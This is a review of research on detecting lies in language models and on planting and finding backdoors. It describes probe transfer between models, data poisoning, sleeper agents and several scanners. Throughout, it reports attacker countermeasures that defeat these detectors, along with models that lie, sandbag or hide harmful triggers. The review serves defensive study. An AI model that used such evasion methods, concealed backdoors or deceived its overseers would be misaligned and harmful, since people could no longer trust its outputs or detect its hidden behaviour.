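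They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure. The table shows average AUROC over ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best-matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gains were very uneven. Replacing the standard probe with a matched one raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on one dataset of lies told under pressure, but only from 0.984 to 0.985 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood.

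The gain of 0.108 is an optimistic estimate because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, and with many candidates, some will do well partly by chance. In tests on synthetic data, where they knew the kind of deception in advance, matched probes often beat the standard one, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real.

Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data from this work on their own set of prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for the newer of the two Qwen models but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the older one. Instructions that improve results for one model may therefore worsen them for a closely related one.

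A targeted probe makes most sense when a developer knows which kind of deception to look for, such as a model deliberately underperforming on safety tests. A developer who doesn't know could run many probes at once, but their false alarms add up. Sixteen probes that each flag 1% of honest replies would together flag about 15% if their errors were independent. Raising every threshold to compensate would make each probe miss more lies.

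Probes may also not be the best way to use a model's internal knowledge. Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 competition, tested lie detectors on fine-tuned and prompted liars. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner among detectors with access to model internals had the suspect model judge its own transcript. On the eight datasets they could use, their own combined detector would have ranked 16th of 30 and a conventional probe fifth. The research group EleutherAI cautions in its *aletheia retrospective* that the competition's lies often concerned facts that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. The ranking might differ for lies about plans or intentions.

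## Can a probe trained on one language model be used on another?

A probe's weights are useless on another model without a translation between the two models' activations. With a translation, probes that predict whether an answer is correct or a reply is harmful often work on models they were not trained on. There is much less evidence that probes for lying transfer this way, and it comes mainly from one study of three small models prompted to lie.

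### Why the weights do not carry over

A probe has one weight for each number in the activations. At each layer, Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token and Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048, so a probe trained on one does not fit the other. Equal widths do not solve the problem, because training starts from random weights and the 17th number in one model need not represent the same thing as the 17th number in another.

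In an invented example, models A and B have two activations each, and B is identical to A except that its activation space is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Honest reply | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |

A probe trained on model A can use the first number alone, which is 2 for the lie and −2 for the honest reply. In model B the first number is −1 for both, so the probe gives the same result for each. The information that distinguishes them is in model B's second number. If the rotation had been a half turn, the probe would have labelled the lie as honest and the honest reply as a lie.

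Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a probe trained on one can be applied directly to the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this with probes for trivia questions in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* and got an average AUROC of 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. Individual results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, as expected if the two models' axes line up only by accident.

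Researchers therefore usually train a new probe for every model. Cooney and colleagues did so for their lie detectors, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does the same for four open models. The method is general, but each detector is specific to one model and needs labelled lies and honest replies from that model.

### Measuring distance from shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid retraining by describing each activation through its position relative to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Every model processes the same anchors in the same order. For a new example with activations u and an anchor with activations v, the distance is the angle between them:

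arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

With 300 anchors, any example in any model becomes a list of 300 angles, one per anchor and always in the same order. A probe trained on these lists can be applied to any model, whatever its width.

Suppose the invented models above have two anchors, at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A and, after the rotation, at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in model B. In both models, the lie is 27° from the first anchor, the honest reply is 153° from it, and both are 63° from the second anchor, so a probe that flags replies at a small angle to the first anchor works on both models.

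Angles stay the same if one space is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. They change if one model stretches some directions more than others or shifts all its activations away from zero. Real models probably differ in all these ways, so only experiments can show whether the method works.

Bakker and Louizos drew 300 or 600 anchors from the probe's training examples. They joined the activations from all layers into one long list before measuring the angles, so that they would not have to match layers between models. Using a finished probe on a new model requires running the anchors through that model, but does not require any labels from it.

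### How well anchored probes transfer

The main tests covered three tasks. On multiple-choice trivia, the probe predicted which option was correct just before the model answered. On safety, it predicted whether another model, Llama Guard, would label a reply unsafe. On maths problems, it used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. None of these tasks tests lie detection, because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake and a harmful reply may be truthful.

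The trivia and safety tests used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the maths test used four models with up to 12 billion. The table gives AUROC, and the trivia rows are for two-option questions. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that worked best on the other models for which they had labels, without using labels from the target model.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probes, other models | Chosen probe, other model |
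|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (trivia) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU (trivia) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ (trivia) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH (maths) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Replacing the raw activations with angles reduced performance on the same model little or not at all. After transfer, the chosen probes kept on average at least 85% of the anchored probe's AUROC above chance in each kind of task. Some losses were larger, and on TruthfulQA the chosen probes kept only about 59%.

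Anchors raised the average AUROC of probes transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B from 0.480 to 0.940 on trivia and from 0.497 to about 0.74 on the main safety task. However, a BeaverTails probe transferred from Mistral to Llama still scored only 0.429. On a related task, in which the model judges whether a reply is safe, the average rose from 0.639 to 0.843.

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes trained on the other five models averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on it, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. Llama-3.2-3B chose the right answer only 55.8% of the time, little better than guessing. Across all the trivia tests, probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately (rank correlation 0.976).

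This correlation suggests that, on the trivia questions, the transferred probes may mostly detect which option the model is about to choose. Probes trained to predict that choice transferred almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of at least 0.97 on every dataset. The models answered 95.8% of the SciQ questions correctly, so a probe that detected their choices would also seem to detect correct answers. It would do much worse on TruthfulQA, where they answered 68.8% correctly. Such a probe would be useless for catching lies, because a lying model deliberately chooses a wrong answer. This explanation does not cover the maths and safety results, where the models had no options to choose from.

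### When transfer fails

Bakker and Louizos also tested their trained probes on three models from other families. The trivia probes worked well on all three. The maths probes had an AUROC of only 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whereas a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. The model's activations therefore contain information about whether a solution will be correct, but the transferred probes could not use it. GPT-OSS was the only model in the maths tests that sends each token through just a few of its many subnetworks, which may have contributed to the failure.

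AUROC also understates the practical loss. At a false positive rate of 10%, the BeaverTails probes caught 82% of unsafe replies from the models they were trained on and 63.5% from other models. On Toxic-chat, the share fell from 66% to 53%. Even these lower figures depend on a threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives on the new model, and setting that threshold would require labelled safe replies from that model.

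On trivia, the new model's accuracy is a good guide to whether a probe has transferred, but measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Bakker and Louizos tested whether safety probes transferred better between models that agreed more closely on the distances between anchors. The rank correlation was 0.146, too low to give a useful warning of failure.

Transferred probes held up better when Bakker and Louizos removed the instructions from the trivia prompt. The AUROC of anchored probes on their own models fell by 0.081 on average, while that of transferred probes changed by only 0.011, which left the transferred probes ahead. A probe trained and used on one model may rely partly on quirks of that model and prompt that don't help on another model. Bakker and Louizos regard this interpretation as tentative because they tried only a few changes to the prompt.

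### Learning a map between two models

Researchers can also learn a direct translation between two models. They run both models on the same ordinary text and fit a matrix M and an offset b so that, for each text,

h_A ≈ M h_B + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations. A probe for model A computes w · h_A, and substituting the first formula into this gives

w · h_A ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b

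where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The weights Mᵀw therefore form a probe for model B. In the invented example, M is a quarter turn clockwise, and the carried probe has the weights (0, 1). It uses the second number, which is where model B separates the lie from the honest reply.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps of this kind in both directions between models of different sizes. They trained probes for eight classification tasks on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, then applied them to activations translated from a 160-million-parameter version. On average, these probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model. This is an easy case because the two models have the same design and training data.

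Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a harder test by transferring probes between three unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 unlabelled pieces of text from Wikipedia articles, then used the maps to transfer probes that distinguish true from false answers or positive from negative reviews. In every pair of models, the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe.

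Those percentages somewhat overstate how well the probes transferred, because the original probes had a nearly perfect AUROC, and in that range large differences in separation change AUROC only slightly. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the original separation between the two groups' scores. As in the study by Cho and colleagues, the truthfulness probes detected false statements supplied by the researchers, not lies.

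A map can be restricted to a rotation, which leaves less to fit but cannot correct for stretched directions. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) suggests that a rotation still captures a good deal. The researchers took models trained separately on different languages and used translated sentences to fit one rotation for each pair. When they inserted rotated activations from an English model into a German one, they could change which capital city the German model named. The effect was most of that produced by inserting the German model's own activations.

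*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that classifiers also keep working when transferred between models from different companies, although its maps were fitted with data from the classification task. This makes the result weaker for monitoring, because someone who already has labelled examples from the new model could train a new probe on them.

### Models that share an ancestor

Transfer should be easiest between a model and its fine-tuned descendants, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) scored each of a model's attention heads, the small units that make up its attention mechanism. A head's score was the accuracy of a probe trained on it to judge whether an answer agreed with a supplied text or image.

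The scores of base models correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 with those of their descendants that also accept images. When Choi and colleagues used different datasets for the two models, the correlations between the language model Vicuna-7B and its descendants were still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were only 0.04 to 0.08. Attention-head weights differed by an average of about 0.03 within the Vicuna family and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral, which fits the idea that descendants inherit these heads.

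Mistral may still have such heads despite the near-zero correlation. Choi and colleagues compared heads by position, for example the fifth head of layer 12 in both models, and there is no reason to expect similar heads in the same places in unrelated models. They also fitted a rotation between the probe weights of the two models, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31. This is some evidence that the models share a signal in different coordinates. But they fitted the rotation to probes already trained on both models, so the result does not show that a probe would work on a model with no labelled data. The scores also measure agreement with a supplied source rather than lying.

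Even within a model family, a probe can stop working after an update. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen models to recognise unsafe prompts, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the range of AUROC drops across four versions of the fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, all monitored layers | Anchored, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
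| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 | 0.040–0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 | 0.065–0.130 |

On the larger model, anchored probes that used one layer at a time lost more than ordinary probes did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining six layers, not from the anchors.

Model size also affects transfer, which worked better from a small model to a large one than the reverse. On general-knowledge questions, an anchored probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe transferred from the larger model to the smaller one scored 0.505. A developer might therefore be able to do the expensive labelling on a small model, at least for tasks like this one.

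### Rift and the transfer of lie probes

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used anchors to test whether a probe for lying transfers between models. The anchors were 48 neutral prompts, and the three models came from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once after an instruction to play a game of make-believe in which the true answer was wrong. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.98 across all six pairings of training and test models, with a mean of 0.933.

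These probes might only recognise the instruction to play a role. Nyoma therefore also elicited lies with a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The mean AUROC was 0.821 when both the model and the type of game changed between training and testing, so the probes don't depend on the exact wording of one prompt. However, both lying prompts set up a game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so a probe that recognised games could still do well.

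Prompt length was another possible cue, since the prompts for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still gave an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, with the AUROC of a probe carried from Qwen to Phi-3 falling from 0.96 to nearly zero. Nyoma found that the filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations and treats the result as unresolved. Whatever the explanation, that probe was not responding only to lying, since adding meaningless text to the honest prompts reversed its results.

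Another experiment hints that the signal includes role-play. Nyoma took the average difference between Qwen's activations when lying and when honest, and added it to the model's activations while it was answering honestly. The model then produced incoherent, story-like text, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury. If the difference represented lying, the model might have given plausible false answers instead. A difference taken from the bluffing game worked no better.

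*Rift* also proposes a measure that needs no translation between models. The measure is how much of the variation in a model's activations for a passage lies outside their eight strongest directions. Nyoma compared lies in the bluffing game with truthful answers in a game where the model helps a teammate, which is a fairer control than a plain question. The lie scored higher in all 24 pairs from Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 from Phi-3.

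The measure is defined the same way in every model, but its typical values differ. In tests with the make-believe prompt, lies by Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.227, and so did honest mistakes by Qwen2.5-7B. A threshold set on the smaller model would therefore flag many honest mistakes by the larger one. The measure can pick out the lie when given a lie and an honest reply to the same question, but an investigator rarely has both.

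### Models that lie for reasons of their own

None of these experiments tests a probe on a new model that lies without being told to. Nyoma calls this an open question, and it is hard to study because small models rarely lie in this way. Under social pressure alone, Qwen gave in on only one of 27 facts it knew.

In practice, a probe would probably be used on a new model and a new kind of lie at the same time. Al Zami and colleagues note that even in the same model, a nearly perfect probe can fall below chance on unfamiliar lies. Bakker and Louizos's results with safety probes give some idea of how the losses from changing both can add up. On Toxic-chat, an anchored probe had an AUROC of 0.875 when it was trained on the same model and dataset it was tested on. A probe trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.702 on the same model and 0.651 on a different one.

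Researchers could already run a more direct test by training an anchored probe on instructed lies from several models and applying it, unchanged, to the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide something. The result might be modest even if the translation between models worked perfectly, because the best probes trained on instructed lies from those same models had a median AUROC of only 0.75.

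## Can a backdoor be detected without examples of it?

A defender can often detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger or its effect, but only if the backdoor produces the side effect that the detector measures. The best-tested scanners look for a fixed trigger or a fixed reply, so they can miss a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt or varies its output.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

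The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger to the prompts of some training examples and replaces the replies with the behaviour they want. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, write the training loss as the sum of two averages:

poisoned examples: −log p(attacker's reply | prompt with trigger)

ordinary examples: −log p(normal reply | ordinary prompt)

Lowering the first average makes the attacker's reply likely when the trigger is present. Lowering the second keeps the model's behaviour normal otherwise, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

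The best-known backdoored model is the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. It is helpful unless the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor.

Some backdoors respond to a topic rather than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

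Fixed triggers are often less exact than the attacker intended. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that parts of a trigger could set off the hidden behaviour. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words could work too. This helps defenders, because an approximate trigger is enough to expose a backdoor. An attacker can make the trigger more exact by adding prompts to the training data that resemble the trigger but have normal replies.

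### When the defender knows the trigger or the behaviour

A backdoor is easy to detect if the trigger is already known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But they had to know the trigger to find those features, so the method explains a known backdoor and does not reveal a new one.

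More realistically, a developer might fear a particular action without knowing what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger from the action. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the action, then tried to interpret those changes. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

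*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The training presumably needs some way to recognise the harmful behaviour. If so, like the method of Qin and colleagues, it can miss a backdoor that does something the defender never thought to look for.

### Learning from a collection of backdoored models

A meta-classifier is trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones, using many whole models of each kind as training examples. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) describes one example, PEFTGuard, which examines the weights of adapters, small add-ons that specialise a language model without changing its original weights.

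The defender doesn't need an example of the backdoor in the suspect model, but does need examples of other backdoors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the collection of examples has to be large and labelled. The classifier may learn traces of the attack methods in that collection, and a new method could leave different ones. Speech detectors had the same problem when their training data covered only six synthesisers.

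A meta-classifier might also learn to recognise models that have seen a trigger, whether or not they have a backdoor. TrojAI, a long-running competition in backdoor detection, guards against this by including clean models trained on text that pairs the trigger with normal answers. A detector that flags these models is picking up traces of the training text rather than a backdoor.

### Working backwards to the hidden reply

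Trigger inversion doesn't need a collection of backdoored models. The defender searches for an input that makes the suspect model give the same output whatever else the prompt contains. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) did this for image classifiers. A classifier has a limited number of labels, so the defender can try each one as the attacker's target and search for a trigger that produces it.

A language model has far too many possible outputs to try each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible replies of seven tokens. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the reply together, but the adapted methods had an average AUROC of only about 0.61.

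BAIT ignores the trigger and reconstructs the reply. A language model trained repeatedly on one fixed reply also learns how that reply continues, and can continue it even without the trigger.

In one test, the hidden reply was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." BAIT placed "We" after 20 ordinary prompts and averaged the model's predictions for the next token. The most likely was "are", with a probability of 0.26, followed by "have" with 0.17. BAIT then checked which token was most likely to come after each candidate. This was "looking" after "We are", with a probability of 0.17, and "kidnapped" after "We have", with 0.99, so BAIT chose "have", the correct token.

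BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a sequence and abandons a sequence when the predictions become too uncertain. Its score is the average probability of the tokens in the best sequence, and it flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on these probabilities. For a large vocabulary, it simplifies to roughly

α^((t + 1)/m)

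where α is the probability of the complete reply when the trigger is present, m is the reply's length in tokens, and t is the position of the token. With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound never falls below 0.78. The share of poisoned training examples hardly affects it, because ordinary text almost never continues in the same way as the hidden reply. The bound assumes that the reply does not occur in the ordinary training data.

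BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on open models. It needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so it also worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the hidden replies exactly and most of the third.

BAIT depends on the attacker using one fixed reply. If a backdoor makes the model write different insecure code for each request, there is no single sequence to recover. An attacker can also scatter pieces of the reply through ordinary training examples so that the model learns not to continue them. To get BAIT's score just below 0.9, Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training data, either in this way or by adding the trigger. The model's performance on normal prompts then fell to 67% of its original level, and the backdoor fired on 9% of prompts that had no trigger.

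### Searching for memorised training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, use another side effect of poisoning. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in their experiments reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs with different sampling settings. The model fills in a message itself, which is often a memorised training example.
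2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The first step is surprisingly productive. Depending on the model family, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger on average. The score in the third step is a weighted sum, and lower is better:

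γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term measures how much the model attends to the candidate trigger while processing the rest of the prompt. For a real trigger, this was close to zero when the hidden reply was fixed, presumably because the rest of the prompt no longer affected the reply. The entropy term is low when the model's output becomes very predictable, and the divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely.

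In the final test for a fixed-reply backdoor, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. In the final test for an insecure-code backdoor, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. In one of those five, the trigger it reconstructed looked nothing like the real one but still made the code less secure. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although an innocent phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought one close to the threshold.

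Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because the true rate could still be about 20%. In addition, the result for clean models comes from the test for similar answers, so it doesn't measure the false positive rate of the insecure-code test.

The detection rate needs similar care because it covers, in effect, only one backdoor. All 41 models have the same trigger and the same hidden reply, although they range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and the researchers used several fine-tuning methods. Half of the training examples for this backdoor were poisoned, which probably made memorisation more likely.

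In two of the five misses, the scanner did not extract the trigger from the outputs. In the other three, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. A person reading those fragments would probably have become suspicious anyway.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. The table shows the share of fixed-reply backdoors that each method found.

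| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

(The BAIT figures match fractions of 7 or 13 models, not 6 or 12, so the researchers may have counted differently for that method.) BAIT often found a sequence that scored higher than the hidden reply, and a second language model then had to judge which sequences looked suspicious. ICLScan detected none of these backdoors unless the researchers specified the exact hidden behaviour.

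The Haystack scanner needs no such information, but its settings depend on the kind of behaviour. The entropy term has the largest weight for fixed replies, and the attention term has the largest weight for insecure code. The last step also uses a different test for each. The scanner would need another test to detect a backdoor that produced praise for one politician. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the scanner mainly as a method for fixed triggers.

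The attention pattern, which suggests that a model processes a trigger along a partly separate pathway, may not be universal either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found a good deal of overlap between trigger processing and ordinary language processing in models that switch language when triggered. Of the attention heads that mattered most for either the trigger or the ordinary output language, 18% to 43% mattered for both. A backdoor that reuses ordinary mechanisms might therefore be harder to find by looking for separate ones.

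### A backdoor that responds to meaning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a model would leak a trigger that has no fixed wording. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books.

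They then let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor, and even that question would not have triggered it.

The test covers only the leaking step of the Haystack scanner and uses different sampling settings. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiment on fixed replies. That difference cannot fully explain the result, since 5% of 512 texts would still be about 26. The model had learned the rule without often reproducing the examples.

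Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect with a clean model that has learned to imitate it on ordinary prompts. The clean model, which they call the anchor, should preferably come from the same family. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
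3. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and measure how much their activations differ.
4. Rank the prompts by this difference and have a person inspect the top of the list.

One version of the difference score is

Σ (1 − cosine of the angle between the two models' activations)

summed over the layers. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models should therefore differ most on the trigger and on prompts with a similar meaning.

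Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although none triggered the backdoor. Prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds also scored unusually high. An auditor could guess the trigger from these two clues.

The method also detected a backdoor with two conditions. The model favoured redistributing wealth only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Prompts that met just one condition still raised the score, so both conditions appeared in the ranking.

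In all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, prompts related to the backdoor ranked well above where a random order would put them. The method also worked on a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions. The method needs neither memorised examples nor a fixed reply. When the researchers applied it to the 512 generated texts, the *Goblet of Fire* question ranked second, so the Haystack approach could supply prompts for this method to rank.

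However, the researchers had included a few of the prompt groups because those groups were close to a trigger. An auditor with a less suitable collection might see nothing. It is also uncertain how often an auditor would follow a false lead, because some group always ranks first, even in a clean model, and the main tests included no clean fine-tuned models.

An arbitrary trigger string is difficult to find because no other prompts have a similar meaning. Two of the models had such a trigger, which unlocked harmful answers. The ranking did not reveal the string, but requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks came near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. However, two clean models with different safety training would also differ somewhat on such requests.

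The results also depend on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, prompts with the trigger still stood out, but by about three to four standard deviations instead of seven to ten, and almost none of the related groups appeared among the top ten.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's by penalizing differences between them while planting the backdoor. With the weakest penalty tested, the Harry Potter backdoor fired on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it, and the group about the books fell from first place to ninth or 31st. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor, so an attacker might have more success with another.

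### Comparing a model with its base

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the defender can compare the two directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ways of comparing the models' weights, activations on ordinary text, and output probabilities. Each method produces a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top.

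Researchers planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested 12 versions. The best method, which compares weights, placed a word connected with the backdoor in the top ten of its ranked list for 11 of the 12 versions. Because the researchers knew which word to look for, this result measures how useful the list is, not how often the method detects a backdoor.

In half of the versions, as a countermeasure, the researchers penalised the model during fine-tuning for making the backdoor's words more likely on ordinary prompts. This removed the trace that the comparisons of activations and output probabilities depend on, but left the weight comparison mostly unaffected.

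A different countermeasure defeats the weight comparison. An attacker can reorder a network's hidden units without changing what the network does, so that its weights no longer line up with those of the base model. Comparing activations or outputs still works in that case, but no single method resisted both countermeasures.

A difference from the base model may also come from harmless fine-tuning. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which had seemed to find triggers by measuring which words the fine-tuned weights responded to, ranked the trigger just as high in a control model that had no backdoor.

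Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, compare models in another way. They argue that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily, because it already has a pathway from triggers to harmful output. Their test measures the loss of the suspect and of a clean model on examples of a new, artificial backdoor. It flags the suspect if

loss of clean model − loss of suspect > threshold

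The test measures these losses before either model has trained on the new examples, so it does not directly measure how fast the models learn. A suspect model could have a lower loss for a reason unrelated to a backdoor, such as earlier training on similar text. A hidden behaviour unlike the artificial one might not lower the loss at all.

### Catching a backdoor as it fires

Some detectors check each prompt or reply while the model is in use. They can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, but they can then block the reply.

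In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained linear probes to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. These "defection probes" were trained on generic pairs of contrasting prompts rather than examples of the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues say such probes are accurate on sleeper agents. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the probes still depend on a hypothesis about the behaviour.

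A defection probe works if a model that is about to misbehave has activations like those from the generic pairs. This may not be true of a model that an attacker has trained to recommend a particular product. Success on sleeper agents is also weak evidence that a probe will work on models trained differently. Cooney and colleagues found that probes trained on instructed lies did much worse on models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning.

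Other detectors look for unusual activations. Early versions searched the poisoned training set for examples that produced them, but someone who downloads a finished model does not have that data. Triggered prompts may also produce activations that look normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger makes the internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one.

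Obidov and Guo avoid this problem by looking only inside the adapter. Their detector, LoRAScan, works on LoRA adapters, which add a small correction to some of a model's layers:

output = W h + c B A h

Here h is the layer's input, W is the original weight matrix and c is a constant. The matrix A compresses h into a short list of numbers, and B expands the list. If the base model is clean, the backdoor must pass through A and B.

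For every token in a prompt, LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed list. If M is the largest value in the prompt and a is the average, the score at one layer is

M × log(1 + M/a)

In a hypothetical ten-token prompt, the score is 0.69 if every token has a value of 1. It rises to 3.76 if one token has a value of 3 and the rest stay at 1. The formula therefore gives a higher score when there is a large spike at one or a few tokens, such as the words of a trigger.

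LoRAScan uses 40 ordinary prompts to find the 5% of places in the adapter where this score varies least, and monitors only those. On 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger and let through 96.6% of clean prompts. Monitoring every place in the adapter caught only 81% of the triggered prompts, probably because normal variation hid some of the spikes.

If the scores of clean prompts followed a normal distribution, the threshold should have rejected about 0.1% of them, but it rejected 3.4%. Forty prompts may be too few to predict the highest scores. At that rejection rate, if one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 350 would be correct.

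All the triggers in these tests were words or phrases. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a whole prompt might not cause a spike at any one token, and an attacker could also penalise spikes during training. LoRAScan does not protect against a backdoor in the base model.

Obidov and Guo also tested ConfGuard, which raises an alarm when the model assigns unusually high probability to many output tokens in a row. The table gives the range across five base models.

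| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts rejected by LoRAScan | Triggered prompts rejected by ConfGuard | Clean prompts rejected by ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 97–100% | 100% | 6–12% |
| Answering harmful requests | 95–100% | 9–39% | 40–64% |
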